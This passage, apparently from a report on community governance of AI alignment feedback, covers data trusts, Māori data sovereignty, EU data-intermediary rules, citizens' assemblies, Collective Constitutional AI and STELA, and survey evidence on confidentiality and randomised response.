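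The ODI also commissioned a legal report, which concluded that data is not property and so nobody can hold it in a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust can hold rights instead. Trustees already hold bank accounts, which are only rights to receive money from the bank.

The GDPR lets people appoint a non-profit organisation to lodge complaints and go to court for them, but in 2019 it did not let them hand over their rights to see, move and erase their data. Delacroix and Lawrence took this obstacle more seriously and wanted legislation to remove it.

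Alignment feedback largely avoids that obstacle. Delacroix and Lawrence were mostly concerned with data that companies already hold, such as shopping records and social media posts, which a trustee would need legal rights to recover. The developer doesn't yet have the congregation's opinions, so the trustee can collect them directly. Its bargaining power comes from being able to withhold them from the developer.

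### From a question to a released result

Nobody has published a standard procedure for a feedback trust, but the parts described so far fit together roughly as follows.

1. The members of the congregation sign a deed that appoints the trustee and sets the purpose, for example to improve how AI models answer Muslims with religious doubts. It lists forbidden uses and explains how members can replace the trustee or leave.
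2. One employee checks that each person belongs to the congregation and hands out random single-use codes, without recording who gets which.
3. The developer submits its questions. The trustee rejects any that are misleading or that reveal too much about the person answering.
4. Members answer on a phone, on paper or in an interview, using their codes. Other staff store the answers and never see the list of members.
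5. The trustee runs the analysis on its own machines. It can use the developer's program, but only after somebody independent has inspected it.
6. The trustee releases the agreed result under a licence that names the developer, the model, the purpose and an end date.
7. If the developer wants another result or another use, it has to ask again. The trustee can refuse, or suspend access while it investigates a complaint.

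Unlike a cryptographic protocol, which follows fixed rules, a trustee can use judgement. It can read a written comment, ask the member what he meant, and remove details that would identify him before passing on the point. It can keep a record of what it has released and refuse a request for the total without Yusuf if the developer already has the total that includes him. Because it checks membership, it can also look for manipulation.

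The trustee can also withhold a finding about the whole group, which secure aggregation and randomised response can't do. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), which promotes these institutions, describes their purpose as managing risks to groups as well as individuals. Suppose the congregation fears headlines about the 26% who would help a man leave the faith. The trustee could refuse to publish that percentage, but it would also have to withhold the reward gap of 1.05, because anyone can use Bradley and Terry's formula to convert the gap into 74% and 26%.

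The trustee could instead disclose only which answer won, or combine the congregation's answers with those of several other congregations. It could also give the developer a written principle that members agree on, such as asking about the man's safety before offering any advice. All of these options reveal less about the congregation, but they give the developer less to train on.

### What a trustee can take back

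A trustee can prevent future uses of the feedback much more easily than it can undo past ones. Training on the congregation's labels changes a very large number of the model's parameters slightly, and later training changes the same parameters again, so the model has no separate entry for the congregation that an engineer could delete. To remove the labels' influence exactly, the developer would have to return to the last version of the model from before they were used and repeat all later training without them.

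Data protection law gives only limited help. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, including one for a company with an overriding legitimate interest in continuing to process the data. The right covers only personal data, and a published count of 260 members out of 1,000 usually isn't personal data.

The trustee therefore has most control before it releases anything, when it decides what form the feedback will take.

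| What the developer receives | What it loses when the licence ends | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| A count or percentage | The right to use it | The knowledge, and any model trained with it |
| A copy of a reward model | The right to use the copy, which it must delete | The main model as trained so far |
| Scores from a reward model on the trustee's server | All new scores, immediately | The main model as trained so far, and any scores it saved |
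| A separate adapter for the main model | The adapter, which it must delete | The original model, and anything trained on the adapted model's answers |

If the reward model stays on the trustee's server, the trustee can stop answering requests. A determined developer could still save thousands of scores and use them to train an imitation of the model, so the trustee should limit how many it gives out. An adapter, the small set of added parameters described in the previous section, is the only option in the table that lets a developer remove the feedback completely without retraining. This works if the developer has not merged the adapter into the main model.

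Contract terms can help with the rest. The licence can cover a single version of the model, so the developer needs new permission for the next one. If new versions come out every six months, the trustee gets two chances a year to withdraw. The contract can also forbid the developer to train other models on the licensed model's answers, and require it to deposit money that goes to the community if the developer breaches the contract. Another clause can forbid the developer to pass the feedback to a buyer. Character.AI's planned sale, which would move user data to the buyer, shows why such a clause is needed. However, US bankruptcy law overrides some clauses that restrict transfers or end a contract when a company goes bankrupt.

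These terms bind only the company that signed them, so the trustee cannot enforce them against a competitor that copies the model's behaviour by collecting its public answers. The licence is also useful only if somebody can tell when the developer has broken it.

### Māori speech and the right to refuse

Indigenous peoples have extensive experience in controlling what outsiders do with a community's data. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, which aim to make scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. It objected that making data easier to share does not address who has power over it.

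For alignment feedback, collective benefit would mean that the community gains something from the resulting model. Authority to control would give the community a right to decide, in addition to each member's right to consent. The responsibility principle would require whoever uses the feedback to explain how it benefits the community and to help members gain the skills to manage data themselves. The ethics principle would mean judging harm from the community's point of view, including harm from future uses.

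Delacroix and Lawrence start from individuals who choose to pool their rights, whereas CARE starts from a people that already shares an interest in its data. CARE is therefore better suited to the fear that a group's results will be used against it. But its principles have no legal force of their own, so communities have to write them into licences and contracts.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has acted as this kind of trustee for recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. According to the public broadcaster RNZ (2024), Te Hiku is a charity that started in 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. Its own account of its work, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, connects control over data with kaitiakitanga, a Māori concept of guardianship that carries duties towards the thing guarded and the people it comes from.

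The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* recounts that by 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. Te Hiku worked with Dragonfly Data Science, a New Zealand company, to build a speech recognition system and an automatic transcription tool called Kaituhi. The system needed recordings of people reading known sentences aloud. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours in ten days. This suggests that a community can be generous with its data when it trusts the organisation asking for it.

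Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* reports that large technology companies then tried to buy the rights and Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, recalled that the authorities had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation. He said of the companies, "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

Te Hiku Media lets others use its tools under what it calls a Kaitiakitanga licence. Its terms for one tool, Kaituhi, forbid people to use it to build Māori datasets or language models. Whoever uploads a recording keeps guardianship of it. The same type of licence governs Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology. RNZ's release about recordings involving Te Hiku lists similar conditions: nobody may make money from access to the recordings, or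 rebroadcast or reuse them in ways the parties have not agreed to.

The refusal did not keep the Māori language out of other companies' models. Jones told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation release a speech model. A company that can find recordings elsewhere does not need Te Hiku's permission. A congregation's private opinions are harder to find elsewhere, but a developer can ask other Muslims or go without the feedback. Refusing gives a community real influence only if the developer wants that community's feedback enough to accept its terms.

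Te Hiku is also a developer with its own products. The Māori commentator Taiuru praises its work but notes that it had a conflict of interest when it spoke out against Lionbridge, which was collecting Māori speech. A trustee bound by undivided loyalty could not easily also be a developer. Speech is also simpler than opinion in one respect, because speakers of a language broadly share an interest in its survival, while believers and doubters in a congregation may want opposite things from an AI model.

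### European rules for intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act regulates some of the organisations that pass data between people and companies. According to a summary by the Council of the EU (2026), the Act recognises data intermediation services, which help people and organisations share data, and data altruism organisations, which support the use of data that people make available for the common good. Cooperatives can register as intermediaries.

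The Act has applied since September 2023. An intermediary must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity, and it may not use the data for its own purposes. If it helps individuals exercise their data rights, it must act in their best interest. This duty resembles a trustee's, although the national authority does much of the enforcing.

A feedback trust doesn't fit either category well. The Act's definition of an intermediary excludes some services that transform data and license only the result, so a trustee that releases only totals may not qualify. A data altruism organisation has to be non-profit and serve the general interest, and the people who share data through it can be compensated only for their costs. A community that wants payment for its feedback therefore could not use one. A regulator might also doubt that improving a company's product serves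 the general interest.

In the Data Governance Act's first two years, at most a few dozen intermediaries and only a handful of data altruism organisations registered in the whole EU. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws, is meant to make both kinds of registration more attractive. It would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a shorter version of its rules into the Data Act.

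Intermediaries would no longer have to notify an authority. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, registration would become voluntary, but only registered providers could call themselves recognised in the EU and use the official logo. The aim is to lower barriers to entry, according to a summary published by Cámara de España (2026), Spain's chamber of commerce. Delacroix and Lawrence also wanted trusts to be easy to set up. Less paperwork would help a small community, but members would have to check for themselves whether an intermediary was registered, because an unregistered one could offer a similar service with less supervision.

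Some members of the European Parliament want stricter rules than the Commission does. In a draft opinion, Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI Committee, 2026) calls for stronger registration and supervision and for more safeguards on secondary uses of data. A joint draft from two other committees, published in June, also contains new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

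According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), the member states' April 2026 draft would require intermediaries to give data users fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access, including on prices and terms. A registered trustee might then have to justify serving one developer and refusing another that its members distrust.

The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. A narrower definition would leave people with fewer rights to pool in a trust. Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. On 7 December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest political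 group. The Data Governance Act remains in force for now.

### Money, leaders and court orders

A trust needs staff, lawyers and secure computers, and the developer is the most obvious funder. If the developer paid a hypothetical £50,000 for every result the trustee released, the trust would lose that income each time it refused a request, and a trustee worried about next month's salaries would find reasons to agree. A foundation or a public body could pay instead, and Delacroix and Lawrence expect a mixture of public and private funding.

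If the developer has to pay, it can provide several years' funding in advance, with no right to reclaim it whatever the trustee decides. This reduces the pressure on the trustee until the trust needs to renew the funding. Sharing the cost among several developers would also help, since the trust could continue if one of them withdrew.

Community leaders may be a greater danger to some members than the developer is. An imam or a family elder on the board could try to find out who has doubts, or could release only the results that make the congregation look united. The trustee has a legal duty to treat beneficiaries impartially, so it owes doubters the same loyalty as everyone else. But a doubter who sues may have to reveal his identity, exposing him to the harm he wanted to avoid.

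The deed can reduce this risk by keeping individual answers from everyone in the congregation and giving some board seats to outsiders. It can also require the trustee to report substantial disagreement whenever it releases a result. Doubters could switch to a trust for doubters from many congregations, as Delacroix and Lawrence's idea of switching implies. That trust would need enough members that its results did not identify anyone, and it should keep their membership secret.

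Any organisation that stores answers risks having them stolen or being ordered by a court to hand them over. A trustee's duty of loyalty does not exempt it from a court order. It can challenge the order and, where the law allows, warn the members, but if it loses, it has to hand over whatever it has. Keeping very little is therefore safer. The trustee can delete individual answers once it has checked and counted them, although it then can't reanalyse them. Delacroix and Lawrence also describe a trust in which the data stays where it is and the trustee only decides how others may use it.

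The trustee could also use techniques from the earlier sections, such as processing answers in protected hardware or running the second of two servers that each hold a share of every answer, with neither share meaningful by itself. If phones randomise answers before sending them, the congregation has to accept larger errors in the results, but the trustee can check the questions and negotiate the licence without holding anyone's true answer.

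There are few working examples. The ODI's pilots finished in 2019, and none of the cases here involved a trustee collecting preference labels for an AI developer. Supporters can reply that trusts have managed land and money for centuries, and that feedback needs less new law than the data Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind. Te Hiku's history suggests a practical way to begin. It had broadcast to its community for more than two decades before it built speech models, so people already had reasons to trust it. A union, a student association or a local radio station could likewise collect feedback, under a deed that states its duties to the people who answer.

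## Deliberative assemblies that hand over only their conclusions

In a deliberative assembly, a group of people studies a question, discusses it and writes a recommendation, and the developer receives only that text. Nobody has to keep individual answers, whereas a trustee collects each member's answers and then decides what to release. An assembly takes far more of each person's time than a survey, and members can't easily hide their opinions from one another.

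### From a lottery to a list of recommendations

Most assemblies advise governments. The City of Boulder, Colorado, for example, brought together 43 randomly selected residents on seven Saturdays to discuss neighbourhood planning. In 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, held an assembly to advise on how the county government should use AI. An assembly advising a developer on a model's behaviour could follow the same steps.

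An assembly needs a question and someone with power over the outcome who promises to respond. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly. After the assembly reported, the council was to say which proposals it did and did not plan to carry out, and why.

The organisers then choose members by lot. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that its programme Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software called Panel to draw a representative group of 40. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, staff also delivered about 250 letters by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Members were offered $500 for about 40 hours of work.

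A simple draw from everyone who replied would favour people with spare time and an interest in the subject. Organisers correct for this with quotas, which reserve seats for each age group, gender or district in proportion to the population. In the invented congregation, the branches of 600, 300 and 100 members would get 24, 12 and 4 seats in a 40-seat assembly. Quotas work only for traits that people will declare on a form. The congregation could not reserve seats for doubters without asking who they were, though an unbiased draw would select about four of them.

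Members next hear evidence. In Snohomish County, members discussed their shared values before the experts spoke, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. The speakers included AI specialists from the University of Washington, a law professor, and a city councillor who also worked for Dell. The congregation's assembly might hear from an imam, a person who has left Islam, a family therapist, and one of the developer's engineers. Believers and doubters would both need to find the list of speakers fair.

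After that, members talk in small groups. A facilitator keeps the discussion on the subject and makes sure that quiet people get a turn. The Snohomish groups drafted their recommendations without a template from the organisers. The whole assembly then approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports. The local newspaper also described broad support among members for the 35 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*).

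Accounts differ on how many people took part. New America and the National Civic League give 40. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026), a report for the radio station KNKX, gives 29, as does Mehr Demokratie. New America's total of "more than 1,000 hours" fits the lower number better, since 29 people working 40 hours each would total 1,160 hours.

The assembly accepted that the county would use AI, on the condition that officials disclose when they use it, test new systems in pilot projects, and make a person responsible for any decision about a resident's rights or benefits. Al Hleileh, one of the speakers, recalled that members wanted to know what happens to their data when a supplier is sold, a question that Character.AI's users also faced a few months later.

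### What leaves the room

An assembly produces several kinds of record, and the developer needs only some of them.

| Record | Who needs it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and selection forms | The convenor, to run the draw and pay members | Who took part |
| Notes and recordings | Facilitators, until the drafting is finished | Who said what |
| Individual ballots | Nobody, once somebody has counted them | How each member voted |
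| Vote totals | The developer | How divided the group was, and everyone's vote if it was unanimous |
| Recommendations | The developer | The group's position |
| Reasons | The developer | A member's identity, if a reason relies on a personal story |

The convenor, who could be the trustee from the previous section, can keep the records in the first three rows and destroy them when the work is done. With a secret ballot, even the convenor never learns how an individual voted.

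Civic assemblies usually work much more openly. The Snohomish assembly opened its meetings and materials to the public, and members gave their names to reporters. That openness helps residents judge whether a government's process was fair, but it would be dangerous for an association of undocumented workers. Such a group would have to meet in private and let an independent observer sworn to secrecy check the process. The Snohomish assembly also planned an outside evaluation by the Federation for Innovation in Democracy.

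An assembly's written reasons are its main advantage over the methods in the earlier sections. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of what the public thinks of a proposal. A count of preference labels has the same weakness. If 26% of the congregation prefer the answer that helps the man tell his family, the developer can't tell whether the other 74% objected to the advice or to its tone. An assembly could recommend that the model ask about his safety before advising him, because some families react violently. The developer could then apply the same reasoning to a woman who wants to marry outside the faith, a case the assembly never discussed.

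A developer can train on an assembly's conclusions by using vote totals as preference labels. If 30 of 40 members prefer the second of two answers, the Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(30/10), or about 1.10, higher than the first. But at ten minutes per pair, 40 hours of discussion would cover only 240 pairs, and developers want thousands. The developer can instead turn the assembly's recommendations into written principles and have a model apply them to as many pairs as necessary.

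### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic calls the second approach Constitutional AI and the full list of principles the constitution. Anthropic's staff compiled the original from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried replacing it with one written by the public. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, so the developer was running the exercise itself.

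A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The team could not match by race because the company's tools did not track it. The team also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but can't reply to one another. The team supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired directly by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

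The researchers then removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and out-of-scope statements, which left 275. For example, they cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution would not give the model the means to do so.

To choose among the rest, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis's software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. For each statement s, the measure multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each cluster agrees:

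GAC(s) = P(agree | cluster 1, s) × P(agree | cluster 2, s) × …

The result is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any cluster rejects the statement completely. Suppose the software sorted the congregation into its 900 believers and 100 doubters. The percentages in the last row come from the earlier example, and the others are invented.

| Statement | Believers who agree | Doubters who agree | All members who agree | Group-aware consensus |
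|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about his safety before giving advice | 92% | 95% | 92% | 0.87 |
| Encourage him to keep attending Friday prayers | 95% | 30% | 89% | 0.29 |
| Help him plan how to tell his family | 20% | 80% | 26% | 0.16 |

A majority vote would adopt the second statement, while group-aware consensus gives the doubters something close to a veto. But that protection depends on how people are clustered. If the main division in the congregation were between old and young, with doubters spread evenly across both, 89% of each cluster would agree with the second statement, and its score would rise to 0.78 without anyone changing their vote. The score also depends on the number of clusters. When 85% of every cluster agree with a statement, it scores 0.72 with two clusters and 0.61 with three.

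Polis found two clusters among the Americans. Statements scored 0.64 on average, with a range of 0.04 to 0.96. Huang and colleagues accepted statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They matched the length to make training more likely to succeed and the two constitutions easier to compare, and they acknowledge that they had no true reference point for it.

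Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

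### The model that the public's rules produced

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the participants' principles and the Standard model used Anthropic's. Human raters compared the models' answers, and their choices determined the models' Elo ratings, which use the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
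|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Public input therefore had almost no effect on the model's abilities. The paper also calls the two models equivalent on harmlessness, but the Standard model scored 22 points higher, a difference that just reaches statistical significance. With a gap this small, raters would prefer the Standard model in about 53% of comparisons.

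The Public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, including religion, gender identity and nationality. The test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions about a text when the text doesn't contain the answer. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle about accessibility.

Another test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The Public model resembled every group slightly less than the Standard model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial model, which wouldn't sound like any of these groups. Measuring how closely a model echoes a community's opinions doesn't show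 a developer how that community would like the model to behave.

The Public model was more forthcoming on matters of evidence. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure that it was real, whereas the Standard model declined to answer. Huang and colleagues selected such examples by hand and had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as "be impartial" and "protect the user", which could easily conflict in a reply to the doubting Muslim.

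This experiment shows that a developer can train a working model on principles from the public. It didn't test deliberation, because participants voted alone and never heard one another's reasons. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce a more considered result. The experiment also didn't test withholding raw answers from the developer. The team collected no names and identified people by random numbers, but it held the data and published an anonymised version, along with the calculations that assigned each participant to a cluster. A distrustful community could have an independent convenor run Polis and pass only the finished constitution to the developer.

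### Rules from four communities

Google DeepMind tried a method with more conversation and far fewer people. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight video discussions with 44 people in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. Each discussion was limited to one group: women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. Each participant received $150.

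Before the sessions, specialists in online abuse listed the kinds of harmful speech that each group faces. The researchers used a language model to generate hundreds of conversations on these themes and picked between six and ten for each session, preferring ambiguous cases to obvious insults. Participants rated most of these conversations in advance on a seven-point scale of appropriateness and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and privately rated each one again. In the first session with each community, the researchers also asked what was missing, and they used the replies to prepare the second.

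In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships for a doctorate. The chatbot first said the user would probably qualify, then withdrew this after learning that the user had worked as a software engineer for five years. Participants thought the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion that might discourage someone from applying. Two researchers turned such comments into rules, for example that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions. They kept the participants' reasons with the rules, and outside experts checked the wording against what people had said.

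Bergman and colleagues compared the resulting 38 rules with the rules developers had written for the chatbots Claude (Anthropic), Sparrow (DeepMind) and Llama 2 (Meta). A rule could count in more than one category.

| Type of rule | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Be humble about what it knows | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
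| Avoid harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |

Although the team had shown participants potentially offensive conversations, they mostly emphasised matters other than harm. They wanted accurate, careful answers that took their circumstances into account. Impartiality also came up strongly in Collective Constitutional AI, which used a different method and a sample of the general public. Some rules were specific to one community. Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour. Polis would probably have filtered out such a concern if most voters had passed on it, because only agree votes raise a statement's score.

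The study produced the rules but did not train a model on them. Bergman and colleagues say it was neither fully deliberative, because participants did not have to reach agreement, nor fully participatory, because they did not write the rules. A later expert review found tensions between the rules and legal or human rights standards. The researchers left the reviewers' comments out of the published rules, but a developer would have to decide whether the participants' or the experts' judgement prevails.

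STELA gave participants some protection from the developer. Each participant chose two letters as an identifier, and neither the moderator nor the researchers knew their names. But their faces were on video, and a DeepMind researcher attended every session unseen by the participants, so the developer heard everything they said. The team also made transcripts and temporary recordings. An outside convenor could run the same sessions and send DeepMind only the rules and the reasons behind them.

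### Exposure to other members

An assembly can protect its members from the developer much better than it can protect them from each other. Suppose the congregation's 40 members include four doubters and are split at random into five groups of eight. Each doubter has a 54% chance of being the only one in his group. A lone doubter can argue for the answer that helps the man tell his family, and risk suspicion, or he can keep quiet. If he keeps quiet, the assembly's reasons will leave out his, even if it ends with a secret ballot.

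Members can promise confidentiality, but no technology enforces the promise. In an assembly of 40, if each of the other 39 members independently had a 1% chance of repeating what one member said, the chance that at least one of them did would be 32%. If the assembly were split into groups of five that never met each other, the chance would be 4%. Randomised response avoids this risk because people enter their answers only on their own phones.

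Convenors can reduce the danger by recruiting from many towns so that members are strangers, holding a separate assembly for doubters, or letting people write to each other under pseudonyms instead of meeting. Each option has drawbacks. For example, a separate assembly for doubters never has to persuade a believer, and people who know each other only by pseudonym may find it harder to build trust.

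The small number of members also makes a vote an imprecise measure of the community's opinion. Even with a perfect random draw, a 40-person vote of 26% to 74% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, slightly larger than that from asking 1,000 people with randomised response at ε = 0.5. Members are also not typical of their community after 40 hours of evidence and discussion. Supporters see that as the purpose of an assembly, since it produces the judgement that others might reach given the same time. But the rest of the congregation has not heard the evidence and may reject the result.

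The convenor could ask all 1,000 members to approve or reject the finished recommendations, using randomised response to protect their votes. At ε = 1, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points if three quarters approved. Randomising works best when each person answers only one question, as members would here.

### Who sets the agenda

Whoever convenes an assembly sets much of its agenda before anyone speaks. An assembly asked how a model should answer a Muslim who doubts his faith can't easily reply that the model shouldn't discuss his faith at all. In Collective Constitutional AI, the research team wrote the first statements and decided which of the participants' statements were out of scope. In STELA, the research team chose the conversations that participants discussed. Members in Snohomish had more freedom because they started from a blank page, but the county had still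 set the question.

Prominent supporters of taking this power away from developers include the political scientist Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly to consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. This requires evidence that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, from a source that all sides believe. Evaluators can't reassure a company's rivals if the company engaged them and set the limits they judge it by.

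If a community distrusts a developer and the developer picks the assembly's members, speakers and question, people outside the assembly have little reason to believe that the recommendations are the community's own. Independence from the government also matters for undocumented workers, or for a religious minority in a country that punishes its members. Landemore and Tang's global assembly is still a proposal, and it would be much harder to organise than an assembly in a single congregation.

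The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, among others, is trying to make smaller assemblies easier to run. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to have a place in international decisions about AI. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies on AI. A union or a mosque could use such a toolkit without waiting for a developer to invite it, although the campaign aims to influence governments and international bodies rather than how models are trained.

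### Does participation have to be large?

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI. OpenAI wanted methods that could scale, and it required experiments to include at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly, in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, studied the teams' reports and heard from members of six teams. They found that most projects were variations on Polis and shared the assumptions that participation should be scalable, use one procedure for everyone, concern a single general model, and end in abstract principles that a representative sample of people agrees on.

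They object that this design keeps small groups marginal. In a sample the size of Collective Constitutional AI's, a community that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten people, and larger blocs would outvote them. The principles that people agree on also tend to be vague. Republicans and Democrats may both believe that the wisdom of elders is important, but this gives a model little guidance. And a procedure for deciding how AI should behave leaves no room for people to conclude that their community doesn't need AI.

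Moats and Ganguly tried an alternative with a few teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions and then discussed the results. The researchers had expected the teachers to object to culturally foreign examples, such as a sentence about a fox, but the teachers didn't mind the fox. One worried instead that if teachers across the country used the same tool, pupils would learn to predict the questions. A vote on statements the researchers had written in advance would probably have missed this concern.

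Several of the teams accepted parts of the criticism. Carl Miller, who worked on Recursive Public, said principles are a good starting point for discussion but not enough for making policy. A team at the University of Washington had already replaced abstract principles with specific cases, for which participants choose the best answer. The team saw these cases as a supplement to a constitution. OpenAI had acknowledged in its original call that online methods might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. In its later response to the teams' reports, the company agreed that the aim was not just to side with the majority.

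Other teams argued that a process can be both large and personal. The Common Ground project put strangers into video calls of three or four people with a chatbot as facilitator. The chatbot was sometimes clumsy, but participants mostly enjoyed the calls and said they had learned from them. The team thought the method would also work for people who live in the same place. It warned against giving the public complete control, because people may know little about AI or how government works. Ron Eglash, who oversaw a project with African artists, proposed having many local discussions, each with its own procedure, feed into a central one.

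Huang and colleagues' results partly support large-scale voting. They found little polarisation among Americans on how a chatbot should behave, and everyone had an equal chance to propose statements and vote. But low polarisation in a national sample is no evidence that a small minority agrees with the majority about the questions that affect it most. Moats and Ganguly's evidence is also limited, since they found the Kolkata teachers through personal contacts and did not run a large vote on the same subject for comparison.

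Their criticism is most convincing for communities that distrust the developer. One of the ten projects, Inclusive AI, used a chatbot to moderate discussions among disabled people in the United States and participants from the Global South. Satisfaction differed between people who had previously trusted AI and those who had not, and Moats and Ganguly suggest that sceptics may need a human moderator. OpenAI itself noted that people anxious about AI seemed less willing to take part.

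## Who takes part, and whom the results represent

A privacy mechanism is worth using if it leads more people who distrust the developer to take part or makes their answers more honest. Survey researchers studied both effects for decades before the first trained chatbots, by asking people about subjects such as crime, drug use, sex and income.

### What a promise of privacy does

The oldest experiments tested whether promises of confidentiality improve survey response. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller combined the results in *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995) and found that stronger assurances did not improve response in general. Assurances did help when the survey asked for sensitive information, but the effect was small.

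Promises of confidentiality can also make people less willing to respond. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) describes three experiments on surveys about harmless subjects. People were less willing to take part when the promise was more elaborate, apparently because they expected unpleasant or embarrassing questions. In another study, more people refused to state their income in a telephone survey after interviewers reminded them about confidentiality. A developer asking only about a harmless subject, such as whether a model should use shorter sentences, should probably keep its privacy notice short.

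People also have to believe a promise of confidentiality. After a publicity campaign for a 1976 census in Camden, New Jersey, about three fifths of respondents recalled hearing that the law protects census answers, but those who knew this were not significantly more likely to cooperate. The researchers suspected they should have asked whether people believed it. In a 1984 survey, almost three quarters of participants thought a promise of confidentiality would make people more cooperative. Of those who disagreed, 44% said nothing guarantees the promise will be kept. The mechanisms in the earlier sections address that objection better than a privacy policy does, but only if people believe in them.

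For some groups, even a legal guarantee may not be enough. An evaluation of census outreach in 1995, which Mayer also reviews, found that Hispanic residents feared the immigration authorities and warned that undocumented immigrants might never take part. An AI developer that approaches an association of undocumented workers cannot offer a comparable legal guarantee.

### Honesty under randomised response

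Researchers have tested randomised response mainly on people who had already agreed to answer, so the results show how it affects honesty but give little evidence of how it affects participation. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined 38 studies. In six of them, the researchers knew beforehand that every participant had the sensitive trait. On average, 38% of participants gave a wrong answer under randomised response, compared with 49% under other methods.

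If the same rates applied to the 26% of the invented congregation who prefer the first answer, the developer would measure about 13% with direct questions and 16% with randomised response, so randomised response would leave most of the distortion in place. The six studies also had conflicting results. In one, 75% of answers were wrong in face-to-face interviews and just over 50% under randomised response. In another, randomised response did worse, with 28% wrong answers compared with 16%.

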